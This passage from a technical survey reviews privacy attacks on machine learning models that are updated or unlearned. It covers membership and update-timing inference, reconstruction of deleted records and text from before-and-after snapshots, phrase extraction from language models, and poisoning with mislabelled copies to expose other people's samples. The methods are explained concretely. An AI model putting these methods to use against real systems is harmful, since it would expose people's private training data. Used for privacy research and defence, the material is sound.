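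On CIFAR-10, with updates of 250 new samples each, the attacker had to identify both whether a sample was a member and which update it came from. The Delta attack got both right 50.8% of the time after two updates, compared with 25% for guessing, and 38.1% after eight, compared with 6.25%. By the paper's scoring, an attacker who always knew membership but guessed the update would have scored 12.5% after eight updates, so the Delta attack was getting information about when samples were added.

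The Delta attack isn't always better for plain membership inference. When Jagielski and colleagues trained on all the data at each update, Delta did best on CIFAR-10, Back-Front did best on Purchase100, and the two were about equal on Fashion-MNIST. Back-Front may have an advantage where a sample's loss keeps falling in later updates, because it measures the whole fall. Michel and colleagues' isolation result instead favors comparing only the snapshots just before and just after the sample was added, but it doesn't cover operators who keep training on old samples.

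### When the new data looks different

Operators often update a model because the world has changed, so the new data may not resemble the old. To test whether this matters, Jagielski and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles on 5,000 images, then updated it with 50 images that included new kinds of animal and vehicle. In the "hard" version, cars replaced airplanes and birds replaced cats. In the "easy" version, trucks replaced cars and dogs replaced cats. The non-members came from the same shifted mixture as the members, so the attacker couldn't identify members just by recognising the new kinds.

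When the update used only the new data, strengthening the hard shift from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 raised the ratio attack's accuracy from 56% to 69%. At full strength, up to 98% of an attack's most confident flags were correct. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the model has to change a lot to fit unfamiliar samples, and with only 50 of them it partly fits those particular images.

Strengthening the easy shift lowered the attack's accuracy from 69% to 56%. This partly fits the explanation, since the old model could already handle dogs and trucks. But at the weakest setting, the easy shift exposed samples more than the hard one did. The results support the claim that abrupt changes are risky for the people whose data comes first, but not that more change always means more exposure.

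### Working out what was in the update without a candidate

The attacks so far test only samples the attacker already has. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could work out the contents of an update set using only the change in the model's answers.

The attacker picks 100 ordinary samples as a fixed set of probes, none of which has to be in the update set. The attacker sends all 100 to both snapshots and subtracts one snapshot's answers from the other's. For a model with ten classes, each probe returns ten probabilities, so the result is a list of 1,000 differences. The attack works because training on a new picture of a ship also shifts the model's answers on other pictures, and the pattern of shifts depends on the new picture.

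To learn what the patterns mean, the attacker trains a shadow model and updates it 10,000 times, each time from the same starting point with a different known update set. This gives 10,000 lists of differences, each paired with the update set that caused it. The attacker uses these pairs to train an encoder, which compresses each list to 64 numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a guess about the update set. The encoder has the same design in all four of the paper's attacks, but the decoder depends on what the attacker wants to know.

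Two of the attacks target an update on a single sample. One infers the sample's label. It was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either. On a dataset of Instagram check-ins at places in New York, it inferred the type of place 97% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing.

The other tries to rebuild the sample itself. Its decoder starts as half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then restores them. On CIFAR-10 the average squared error was 0.014, less than half the error from picking a random image with the correct label. The full autoencoder's error was 0.0043, but it worked from the original image.

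Salem and colleagues then extended both attacks to larger update sets. With 100 CIFAR-10 images in the update, the attacker correctly identified the most common label 29% of the time, about three times as often as by guessing. On the check-in data, it did so 89% of the time. To rebuild all 100 images, the attacker produced 20,000 candidates with a generative network, sorted them into 100 groups, and kept the most central image from each. During training, the network's loss counted only the closest candidate to each real image, which pushed the network to cover the whole set instead of producing one good image many times.

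With 100 images, the reconstructions were only rough. The error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.036, more than two and a half times the error for a single image. On MNIST, using the average image of the correct digit would have given an error only 5.5% higher. On CIFAR-10, using the average image of the correct class would have given an error 60% higher, so Salem and colleagues recovered more than the type of object there, but the images were blurry.

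The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the target's set-up. Using a shadow model with a different design lowered the attack's performance by less than 2%, and training on check-ins from Los Angeles instead of New York lowered the accuracy for a single label from 97% to 89%. Ten probes were too few for good reconstruction, but increasing the number from 100 to 10,000 improved the results by at most 3.5%. The size of the update matters more. An attack trained on updates of 100 samples also worked on updates of ten, but one trained on updates of ten did much worse on updates of 100.

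Salem and colleagues tested updates of at most 100 samples and always trained on new data alone, so their experiments don't show where the attacks fail. Reconstructions lost detail between one image and 100, which suggests that as updates grow, faithful reconstruction fails well before the attacker becomes unable to estimate the general mix of labels.

### Finding the phrases that became more likely

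A language model gives the attacker a more direct way to search. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, introduced the differential score, which measures how much more likely a phrase became during an update. For a phrase of n words it is

Σᵢ [p₁(word i | the words before it) − p₀(word i | the words before it)],

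where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities under the earlier and later snapshots. A five-word phrase can score at most 5. A relative version divides each increase by the earlier probability, which makes it less sensitive to the random differences between two separately trained models.

The attacker starts with single words, extends each candidate by every possible next word, keeps the highest-scoring extensions and repeats. Scoring every possible phrase isn't feasible, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases. The search requires the snapshots' full lists of probabilities, but no shadow models or prior knowledge of the new data.

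To measure how well the search works, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues inserted canaries such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices" into the training data and retrained from scratch. For most combinations of phrase and number of copies, the canary was the highest-scoring phrase in the search. In a small model trained on about 20 million words of Reddit comments, the NASA canary scored 3.04 with 50 copies but only 0.23 with five. With five copies, or about one canary word per million, a canary made entirely of rare words still scored 2.83, but the signal was weak for every other kind of phrase.

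Adding harmless data to the update didn't protect the canary when the operator retrained from scratch. The canary with 50 copies scored 3.04 both when it was the only addition and when the update also doubled the amount of Reddit data. Larger updates gave more protection in the membership experiments, but there the attacker was looking for the effect of one sample among many others. Here the canary is in the data 50 times, and unrelated comments don't stop the model from learning it.

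Continuing to train the existing model without the old data made the canary easier to find, with scores between 3.25 and 3.56. Mixing in extra data lowered the scores more in that case, at least for some ordinary text. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fine-tuned a Reddit model on messages from a discussion group about the Middle East, in which the phrase "Little resistance was offered" occurs 12 times. The phrase's relative score was 215 when they trained on the messages alone, and 25 when they added other comments equal to 5% of the original data. When they retrained from scratch, it was about 22 with or without the added comments.

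In the discussion-group experiments, having both snapshots also let the attacker recover a phrase from less of its text. Given the single word "Turkey", the search with both snapshots returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. A search using only the updated model didn't find the phrase among its top 10,000 results. The attacker had to supply the first three words to get it into the top 100.

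The search with two snapshots also missed that phrase when it was given no starting word. For "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, the attacker had to supply four of the five words before the full phrase ranked first. So the attack can complete a phrase the attacker partly knows, but it is much less reliable at finding rare sentences when the attacker knows none of the words.

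It does find the topic from nothing. After an update on about 184,000 words from a hockey discussion group, the top results included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". Not every result is a real quotation. "Saudi troops surrounded village" scored well after the Middle East update, but the nearest match in the messages was "our troops surrounded village". An attacker who took the result literally would have been wrong about who was involved.

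### Inferring a changed attribute

Sometimes a person's record stays in the dataset but one value in it changes, for example because they marry or move to another state. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko, 2023) tests whether an attacker who knows the rest of the record can infer the new value.

The attacker tries every possible value of the attribute, measures both snapshots' confidence in the record's true label for each value, and guesses the value for which confidence rose most. In the comparison attack, the attacker has only the later snapshot and guesses the value with the highest confidence. In every case the operator retrained the model from scratch.

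On census records, where marital status has five possible values, the two-snapshot attack identified a change from unmarried to married 38% of the time, and the one-snapshot attack 6%. For a change from married to divorced, the figures were 32% and 12%. The one-snapshot attack did better only on changes from married to separated, with 51% against 43%, mostly because it guessed "separated" too often. When Hui and colleagues ran it on all the training records, it guessed "separated" for 37% of them and "widowed" for 40%, although the two groups together make up only 4% of the data.

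With loan records, where the attribute was one of 51 states, the one-snapshot attack never identified the new state in the tests. The two-snapshot attack worked better when the new state was rarer. Its success rate was 65% for a move from California to South Dakota, which has 0.2% of the records, but only 6% for a move from California to New York, which has 8%. For a move from Virginia to California, the most common state, it was 1%, no better than guessing.

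When several people made the same change at once, the attack usually became stronger. Its success rate for moves from California to New York rose from 6% with one changed record to 29% with ten and 48% with 100. For moves from Louisiana to Texas, it rose from 5% to 27% with ten and then fell to 20% with 100, though Hui and colleagues ran the largest updates only ten times. Repeated canaries gave a similar result. Identical changes reinforce each other, while other records in an update can hide a change if they pull the model in different directions.

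In the census experiments, Hui and colleagues also helped the attacker by using the same random seed before and after the update, so both networks started from the same parameters and saw their data in the same order. With different seeds, the attack was less successful but still outperformed the one-snapshot attack. The loan results don't depend on the seed, because logistic regression reaches the same solution from any starting point.

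Finding out whose record had changed was much harder than inferring the new value for a known person. In one test, 100 of 1,000 married people became divorced, and the attacker flagged the 100 records with the largest changes in confidence. Twenty of the flags were correct, compared with ten expected by chance. In a larger test, 2,740 of 27,403 married people became divorced. With two snapshots, the attacker flagged 35% of the changed records and 26% of the unchanged ones. With one snapshot, the figures were 11% and 8%. The earlier snapshot led the attacker to flag more people, but only about 13% of the flags were correct in either case, compared with 10% expected by chance.

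## Inferring when a sample was added or deleted

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask a company to delete their data. If the company has trained a model on the data, it may also have to remove the data's influence from the model, which researchers call unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the deleted samples. Approximate unlearning takes less compute because the operator instead adjusts the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on those samples.

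An attacker can compare the snapshots from before and after a deletion. Suppose an operator publishes the average of 1,000 records, exactly 50, then deletes one record at its owner's request and publishes the new average, 49.9. The total has fallen from 50,000 to 999 × 49.9 = 49,850.1, so the deleted record was 149.9. The record had been hard to find before the deletion because it moved the average by only 0.1, but the owner's request exposed it by causing an update in which it was the only change.

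### Detecting a deletion

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), tested whether the same thing happens with trained models. To find out whether the operator has just deleted a particular sample, their attacker sends it to both snapshots and gives the two answers to a classifier. To train this classifier, the attacker builds shadow models and retrains each one many times, leaving out one sample each time. The samples left out are the positive examples, and samples that neither the original nor the retrained shadow model trained on are the negative ones.

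The results are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that an attack scores a deleted sample higher than a sample the operator never used. Guessing gives 0.5. In each case the operator trained on 5,000 samples, deleted one and retrained from scratch.

| Dataset and model | Training / test accuracy | AUC, old snapshot only | AUC, both snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision tree | 85% / 83% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
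| Instagram check-ins, logistic regression | 51% / 44% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Census income, small neural network | 77% / 76% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, small image network | 95% / 95% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 98% / 59% | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94% / 48% | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Because the decision tree overfits very little, its output on a member looks like its output on any similar sample, and an attacker with only the old snapshot can do no better than guess. But when the operator deletes a sample, the output on that sample tends to change more than the outputs on others. For the logistic regression, a classifier given the old and new outputs side by side scored about 0.5, which is also no better than guessing. A classifier given only the distance between them scored between 0.94 and 0.97, so nearly all the evidence was in the size of the change.

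The two small networks also generalised well, yet the second snapshot hardly helped the attacker. Deleting one sample in 5,000 changes a network's outputs very little, and a different random start may change them more. The random start doesn't matter for logistic regression, so only the deletion can change its outputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is relatively independent of overfitting, but it depends on the type of model. AUC averages over all thresholds, so the table doesn't show how many deletions an attacker could identify at a very low false-positive rate.

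Deleting several samples together makes each deletion somewhat harder to infer. For the logistic regression, the attack's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.84 when the operator deleted ten samples at once. When the operator also added ten new samples in the same retraining, the reported AUC was 0.94. This is oddly higher than the AUC for deletion alone, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

A deletion may also expose people who never asked for one. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who has their own data deleted to learn about everyone else's. The attacker compares the model's confidence on other samples before and after the deletion. Confidence stays nearly the same on samples that remain in the training set, because both versions of the model have fitted them, and changes more on samples that were never there. When 5% of the training set was deleted,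 the attack identified remaining members with 91–94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82–86% using either version alone. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its accuracy was 82%, compared with about 70%.

Few users own 5% of a training set. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the deletion, because retraining on the same data with a different random start would probably change a network's answers more on non-members than on members. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, retraining lowered accuracy on fresh images from 81% to 67%, a much larger drop than losing 5% of the data should cause. The SVHN models lost almost no accuracy, so their results are better evidence. When Chen and colleagues deleted only one sample, the AUC for the remaining members stayed below 0.6.

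### Rebuilding a deleted record

The attacks described so far test a candidate sample. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2024) shows that, for linear regression, an attacker who has the model's parameters from before and after a deletion can recover the deleted record without a candidate.

A linear regression predicts an outcome y from a list of features x by multiplying each feature by a parameter and adding up the results, which we can write as xᵀβ. Let C be the matrix that contains, for every pair of features, the sum of their products over all the training records. (If the operator penalises large parameters, C also includes the penalty.) Let b be the sum of every record's features multiplied by its outcome. The best-fitting parameters with the record included, β⁺, satisfy

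Cβ⁺ = b.

Deleting the record (x, y) removes its contribution from both sides, so the new parameters β⁻ satisfy

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) x.

The expression in brackets on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. So multiplying the change in the parameters by C gives the record's features scaled by that error.

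The attacker still has to separate the features from the error. Most regressions include an intercept, which works like an extra feature that equals 1 for everyone. The matching entry in the result is therefore the error, and dividing the result by it leaves the features. Adding the error to the new model's prediction then gives the outcome.

For example, the best line through the four records (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), each written as (feature, outcome), has a slope of 2.2 and an intercept of −0.8. Without (3, 7), the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so the old parameters minus the new ones are 1.2 and −0.8. The entries of C are the sum of the squared features, 14, the sum of the features, 6, and the number of records, 4. Multiplying C by the differences gives 14 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.8 = 12 and 6 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.8 = 4. The second number is the new line's error on the deleted record, and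 the first is that error times the feature, so the feature is 12/4 = 3. The new line predicts 3 for this record, so its outcome was 3 + 4 = 7.

A real attacker doesn't know C, because it depends on the private data. But C describes how features vary together in the population, so the attacker can estimate it from public records of similar people. Bertran and colleagues did this with census data from New York, California and Texas. They deleted one person at a time, fully retrained the income model, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and on the same kind of data, LiRA with 64 shadow models did little better than guessing. So even when a model is too simple to reveal membership from one snapshot, an attacker with snapshots from before and after a deletion can sometimes reconstruct the whole record.

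If the new model already predicts the deleted record perfectly, the error in the equation is zero, so the parameters don't change and the attack fails. If the operator deletes several records at once, the subtraction gives only the sum of their features, each weighted by its own error, so the attacker needs more information to separate them.

For other models the equation is only approximate, and a matrix of second derivatives of the loss replaces C. Bertran and colleagues used this version on image classifiers that train a single layer on top of 4,096 fixed random features. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images clearly resembled the deleted ones, although the classifiers were right only about half the time. The attack did about as well as choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most on one kind of income classifier, a support vector machine with random features.

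Needing the model's parameters does little to hinder an adversary when the model is a linear regression, because anyone can calculate them from exact predictions on enough different inputs. It is a much greater obstacle when the model is a large network.

### Recovering deleted text

With language models, the attacker may want to recover the wording of a deleted passage. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, also titled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this is possible after exact unlearning. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained models and fine-tuned them on the same dataset with 10% removed. By default, the attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and tries to produce the rest.

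The simplest attack has the old snapshot continue the passage, choosing the most probable word each time. Wu and colleagues instead give each possible next word the score

log p₁(word) + w · [log p₀(word) − log p₁(word)],

where p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities before and after the deletion. With w = 1, this is just the old snapshot's log-probability. A larger w favours words that became less likely when the operator removed the passage. With w = 2, a word that fell from 30% to 10% beats one that stayed at 40%, although the old snapshot alone would choose the word at 40%. To avoid nonsense, the attacker considers only words that had at least a minimal probability under the old snapshot.

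On BBC news articles, this raised the share of passages recovered in full from 10% to 22% with Phi-1.5 and from 38% to 44% with Llama 2. In another test, the operator fine-tuned a model on synthetic medical records, and the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The share of deleted records recovered rose from 14% to 21%. With only the new snapshot, the attacker recovered at most about 1% of the news passages and none of the medical records.

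Most of the recovered text was therefore available from the old snapshot alone, before anyone asked for a deletion. Comparing it with the new snapshot increased the leak, by half in the medical example. The comparison added less when the original model had trained longer and memorised more, because more of the text could then be recovered from the old snapshot alone.

Deleting more passages at once made little difference. Adding unrelated text during retraining didn't help much either, even ten times as much as the operator had deleted. This fits the canary experiments by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, where extra data didn't hide a repeated phrase after full retraining.

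Approximate unlearning can expose much more. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the beginning of the passage if the attacker has the parameters of both snapshots. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The simplest unlearning methods change these numbers only for words in the deleted texts, so comparing the snapshots reveals those words. The attacker then builds sentences from them and keeps the ones to which the old snapshot assigns a high probability and the new one a much lower probability.

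When the operator had unlearned eight texts from Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered 90–96% of them exactly, depending on the dataset and unlearning method. With 128 texts, it recovered 71–74%. These models had memorised the texts well. On a smaller model, recovery fell from 84% to 51% when the operator made four passes over the training data instead of six. Without access to the parameters, the attacker has to search the whole vocabulary. On the same small model, trained for five passes, this lowered recovery from 76% to 55%. Exact retraining gave much better protection, though the attack still recovered a small fraction of the texts.

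*TRACE* and the earlier attacks all need something from the old snapshot. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that this is often unrealistic, because operators usually discard the old model after unlearning. Discarding it doesn't help against people who have already downloaded the weights, and an attacker can also save a service's answers before the deletion. But saved answers are useful only if the attacker asked about the right sample before it was deleted. Keeping the old snapshot secret also doesn't protect deleted data if the unlearning fails. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes using only the probabilities that remained in the unlearned model.

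### Following a sample through many updates

Fu and colleagues designed their temporal attack to reconstruct every time a sample was added to or deleted from the training data. The attacker doesn't know how many times this happened, how the operator updates the model, or what else was in each update.

The Delta attack often gets the date wrong, because the model's confidence on a sample also jumps when the sample isn't in the update. But after an insertion, this confidence soon becomes fairly stable, while after a removal it keeps fluctuating. Fu and colleagues therefore train a network to recognise these patterns over several snapshots.

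The attacker trains a shadow model on their own data and updates it as many times as the operator has updated the target. At each update, the attacker adds some samples, removes others and saves a copy of the model. For each of 3,000 shadow samples, the attacker records each copy's confidence on that sample, then labels each point in the resulting series as an entry, an exit or no change.

A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence both forwards and backwards, then learns to predict these labels from the series. It labels each snapshot using only nearby snapshots, and a window of seven to eleven worked best. Once the LSTM is trained, the attacker gives it the real model's confidence series for the target sample.

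The network may give inconsistent labels, such as three entries in a row, although a sample can't enter again until it has left. The attacker therefore drops the points labeled as no change, groups consecutive labels of the same kind, and keeps the label with the highest confidence score in each group. The attacker then pairs each exit with the entry just before it. If the first label is an exit, the sample must have been in the original training data, and if the last is an entry, it is still a member. For example, from labels of exit at snapshot 20, entry at 35 and 36, and exit at 60, the attacker infers that the sample was a member from the start to snapshot 19 and again from 35 or 36, whichever has the higher score, to 59.

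### Scoring an inferred history

Fu and colleagues score the result in two ways. The timestamp score treats each snapshot separately. Precision is the share of inferred membership snapshots that are correct, and recall is the share of true membership snapshots that the attacker found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the paper's example, the sample was a member in snapshots 1–4 and 6–8, but the attacker infers that it was a member in 1–2 and 5–8. Five of the six inferred snapshots are correct, so precision is 5/6, and recall is 5/7 because the sample was a member in seven snapshots. The timestamp F1 is 77%.

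The interval score compares whole periods. All of the inferred period 1–2 and three-quarters of the inferred period 5–8 lie inside true periods, so the average precision is 7/8. The attacker found half of the true period 1–4 and all of the true period 6–8, so the average recall is 3/4. Together these give an interval F1 of 81%.

The interval score is lower when the attacker splits one long period into pieces. If the sample was a member in snapshots 1–8 and the attacker infers 1–3 and 5–8, the timestamp F1 is 93%. The interval F1 is only 61%, because it averages over the two pieces and each covers at most half of the true period.

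An attacker can get above zero on both scores without using the model. Answering "member" for every snapshot gives a recall of 100%. If the sample was a member in half of the snapshots, the precision is 50% and the timestamp F1 is 67%.

### How well the attack dates a sample

Fu and colleagues tested six models on three datasets each. The three language models, Pythia-70M, T5 and GPT-2 Small, went through 80 updates, and the three image classifiers through 60. Most updates replaced 1% of the training data or less.

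Timestamp F1 was 84–91% on the language models and 71–80% on the image models. Interval F1 was lower, at 69–84% on the language models and 64–71% on the image models. With Pythia on SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences, the attack dated 81% of entries to the exact snapshot, compared with 64% for a single-snapshot attack applied to each snapshot in turn.

The experiments also covered two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, over 40 updates. These models generate text instead of choosing a label, so the attacker used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. The timestamp F1 was 84–95%. The single-snapshot attack scored 66–74%, mostly because it labeled almost everything a member. On one dataset it found more than 99.9% of the true membership snapshots, but only 55–59% of the snapshots it flagged were correct.

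The attacker's shadow model doesn't have to match the target closely. On the smaller language models, using a shadow model trained on a different dataset lowered the timestamp F1 by at most five points, and using one with a different design lowered it by about two. A mismatch in update size mattered more, lowering the score by up to 18 points when the attacker practised on updates of 5% and the operator used 0.5% or 1%.

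Larger updates also made the attack stronger when the attacker matched their size, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that samples in a single larger update are usually harder to infer. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger updates have longer-lasting effects, which makes the periods easier to recognise.

### Missing snapshots and rounded models

A real attacker may query the service only now and then. Fu and colleagues randomly hid some of the snapshots from the attacker. In separate tests, they quantised the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. All the results are for Pythia-70M:

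| What the attacker can query | Timestamp F1 | Interval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot | 90.1% | 80.0% |
| Half of the snapshots | 72.8% | 64.7% |
| A quarter of the snapshots | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Every snapshot, 8-bit parameters | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Every snapshot, 4-bit parameters | 63.3% | 62.5% |

With half of the snapshots, the attack scores 73%, while always answering "member" can score 67%, so Fu and colleagues are generous in considering it still effective. With a quarter of the snapshots, the attacker would probably do better without the attack. The attacker misses any sample that is both added and deleted between two consecutive queries, and can date other changes only to the interval between queries.

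Quantisation hides small changes in confidence, even from the attacker in these tests, who knew the method and applied it to the shadow models too. It gives little protection when the signal is stronger. In *TRACE*, the attacker still recovered 95% of the deleted texts after the operator compressed the unlearned Llama 2 model to four bits.

### What the tests leave open

In the temporal experiments, Fu and colleagues used weak comparison attacks, the Delta attack and a single-snapshot attack that needs no calibration for each sample. They didn't compare against LiRA run on every snapshot or against the likelihood-ratio tests of Michel and colleagues, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from reading the whole series.

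The models also overfit heavily. Pythia classified 99% of its SST-5 training sentences correctly but only 43% of the test sentences, which makes the difference between members and non-members unusually large. The attack normally needs confidence values or perplexity, but here its performance dropped by only about three points when the attacker could see just the predicted label.

The operator's removal methods probably also helped the attacker. In the fine-tuning version, the operator trained the model on the removed samples with deliberately wrong labels. The other methods also pushed the model's answers on those samples away from what it had learned. Retraining from scratch without the samples would probably make the removal harder to detect, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it.

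About 99% of the test samples were added to or deleted from the training set during the experiment, and the rest were members throughout, so every sample was used in training at some point. The scores therefore measure how well the attack infers when such samples were added or deleted, but not how often it would wrongly infer a membership history for someone whose data the operator never had.

An attacker with access to a model's internals may be able to infer the order in which it learned different datasets from a single snapshot, without having watched any of the updates. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on six datasets, one after another, and measured its internal activations on samples from each. The average activations for the six datasets lined up in the order of training, and the pattern persisted through thirty further passes over all the data mixed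 together. The method recovers the relative order of whole datasets, but not the date when an individual sample was added.

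## Attackers who also contribute training data

The attackers in the last three sections only watched the model change. If an operator trains on data from the public, such as users' ratings or uploaded images, an attacker can contribute samples, wait for an update, probe the new snapshot, and use the results to choose the next samples to contribute.

An attacker might want to expose other people's samples by making the model react more strongly to them, or to learn which of their own submissions changed the model so that the next ones steer it better. Contributed data helps a great deal with exposing other people's samples, but most experiments showing this involve attackers who contribute once and never adjust.

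### Turning someone else's sample into an outlier

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a ship and wants to know whether it is in the training set. Submitting correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then classify the photograph with high confidence whether or not anyone else had submitted it. The attacker needs the model's output to depend on whether someone else contributed a copy.

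*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that adds mislabelled copies of a sample to the training data to find out whether the sample was already there. It first shows the idea on a classifier that gives each input the majority label among its k nearest training samples. Suppose k is 3 and the target is a picture labelled "ship". The attacker contributes one exact copy labelled "ship", another labelled "car", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "car". If the original is in the training set, the three nearest samples are the original and the two exact copies, so "ship" wins two to one. If it isn't, the altered copy is the third nearest, and "car" wins two to one. One query therefore reveals with certainty whether the original is in the training set, as long as no other training sample is as close to it as the altered copy.

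Mislabelled copies also make the target's presence easier to detect in a neural network, even though a network doesn't hold a vote like this. When a network trains on a sample, the pull on its raw score for the correct label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its confidence in that label. If the network's confidence that a picture shows a ship is already 99.9%, the pull from a correctly labelled copy is only 0.001. If mislabelled copies have lowered that confidence to 2%, the pull from the same copy is 0.98, so an ordinary picture has become an outlier.

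To test this, Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 random images, added up to 16 mislabelled copies of each to the training data, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models whose training data included the same copies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, eight copies per target raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 69% on CIFAR-100. To find half of the targeted CIFAR-10 members, an attacker would wrongly flag 24% of non-members without the copies and 0.05% with them.

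Raising the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% makes the attack usable against people the attacker has little reason to think are in the training data. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the share of flags that are correct rises from 41% to 86%.

In one case, the model's confidence in the correct label for a picture of a ship was 99.99–100% when the picture was a member and 99.98–100% when it wasn't, so the two were impossible to tell apart. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, the ranges were 0.4–28.5% for members and 0–2.4% for non-members. The model became much worse at recognising the ship, but the attacker could infer from any confidence above 2.4% that it had trained on the correctly labelled picture.

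Adding mislabelled copies to the training data increases exposure most for the samples that were previously safest. For the 5% of images that LiRA had found hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the rate was already 73% and hardly changed. So being an unremarkable member of a large dataset doesn't protect someone from an attacker who has chosen them in advance and can contribute data.

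The copies also reduce the computation the attack needs. Attackers normally need shadow models because some pictures are harder than others, but 16 mislabelled copies put all the targets on roughly the same scale. A single confidence threshold for every image then found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% without the copies, which is no better than guessing. The attacker doesn't need the exact picture either, since using a similar-looking one reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

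An attacker who contributes enough training data can make membership easier to infer across everyone else's data at once. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two hospitals that pool their records to train a model, where one supplies half of the data and gives all of its samples the same label. In a test on CIFAR-10, this kind of mislabeling raised the attack's true-positive rate across the other party's data from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Encrypting the records during joint training wouldn't prevent the attack, because the malicious party follows the protocol and manipulates only its own data.

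Contributed text can also help an attacker recover a secret. Tramèr and colleagues put a six-digit number into the training text of a language model. An attacker who added 64 sentences to that text needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, compared with 9,018 without them.

Capping the loss of each sample is a partial defence because it limits the influence of outliers. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of the mislabelled copies, and using more than one copy per target then made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. But the moderate cap barely affected the ordinary attack, and the attack by a party with half the data still worked. A much tighter cap brought the ordinary attack close to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

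In all these experiments, the attacker contributes data once, before training, and sees only the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues trained each model on the targets and the mislabelled copies together, so their results apply most directly to an operator who retrains on all the data. An attacker could in principle make such an operator's model expose a sample added years ago, whereas watching the model alone doesn't make that sample any easier to find. If the operator fine-tunes only on new data, the model trains on the mislabelled copies without the old sample, and this may overwrite whatever trace the sample left.

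### When the model returns only a label

The same mislabelled copies can ruin an attack on a service that returns only labels. With too many of them, the model misclassifies the target whether or not it trained on the correct version, so the attacker sees the same answer either way. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) added the copies from *Truth Serum* to an existing label-only attack, and its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell to zero.

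The attacker needs just enough mislabelled copies of the target sample that a model trained without the target gets it wrong, while a model trained with it still gets it right. That number differs from sample to sample, so Chaudhari and colleagues search for it. Their attacker trains eight shadow models without the target and checks their average confidence in its correct label. If this is above 15%, the attacker adds a mislabelled copy and trains again. As copies are added, confidence falls faster in models trained without the target than in models trained with it, so the search tends to stop while the latter still get it right.

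The attacker then sends the real model 64 slightly altered versions of the target and counts how many the model gets wrong. The fewer it gets wrong, the more likely it is that the target was a member of the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 8.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 29.6% on CIFAR-100, where earlier label-only attacks had found less than 0.1%. It needed an average of only 1.4 contributed copies per target on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, where many targets needed none.

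At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 22.9% of CIFAR-10 members when it chose the number of copies separately for each target, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number.

In the adaptive poisoning attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, the attacker adjusts the poisoning using its own shadow models. It contributes to the real training set once, before training starts, and cannot query the real model until training ends. If training and probing alternated, an attacker could add poisoned copies over several updates and watch for the real model's answer to flip. This might require fewer shadow models, but the attacker would still need to know how many copies it takes to flip the answer of a model that was never trained on the target.

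Training with differential privacy at ε = 4 stopped the attack but lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 49%. The attack's true-positive rate was 0% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Learning what the rest of the data looks like

An attacker may care more about the whole dataset than about any one record. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the example of several companies that pool their emails to train a spam filter. One of them wants to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone, which might show that business is going badly.

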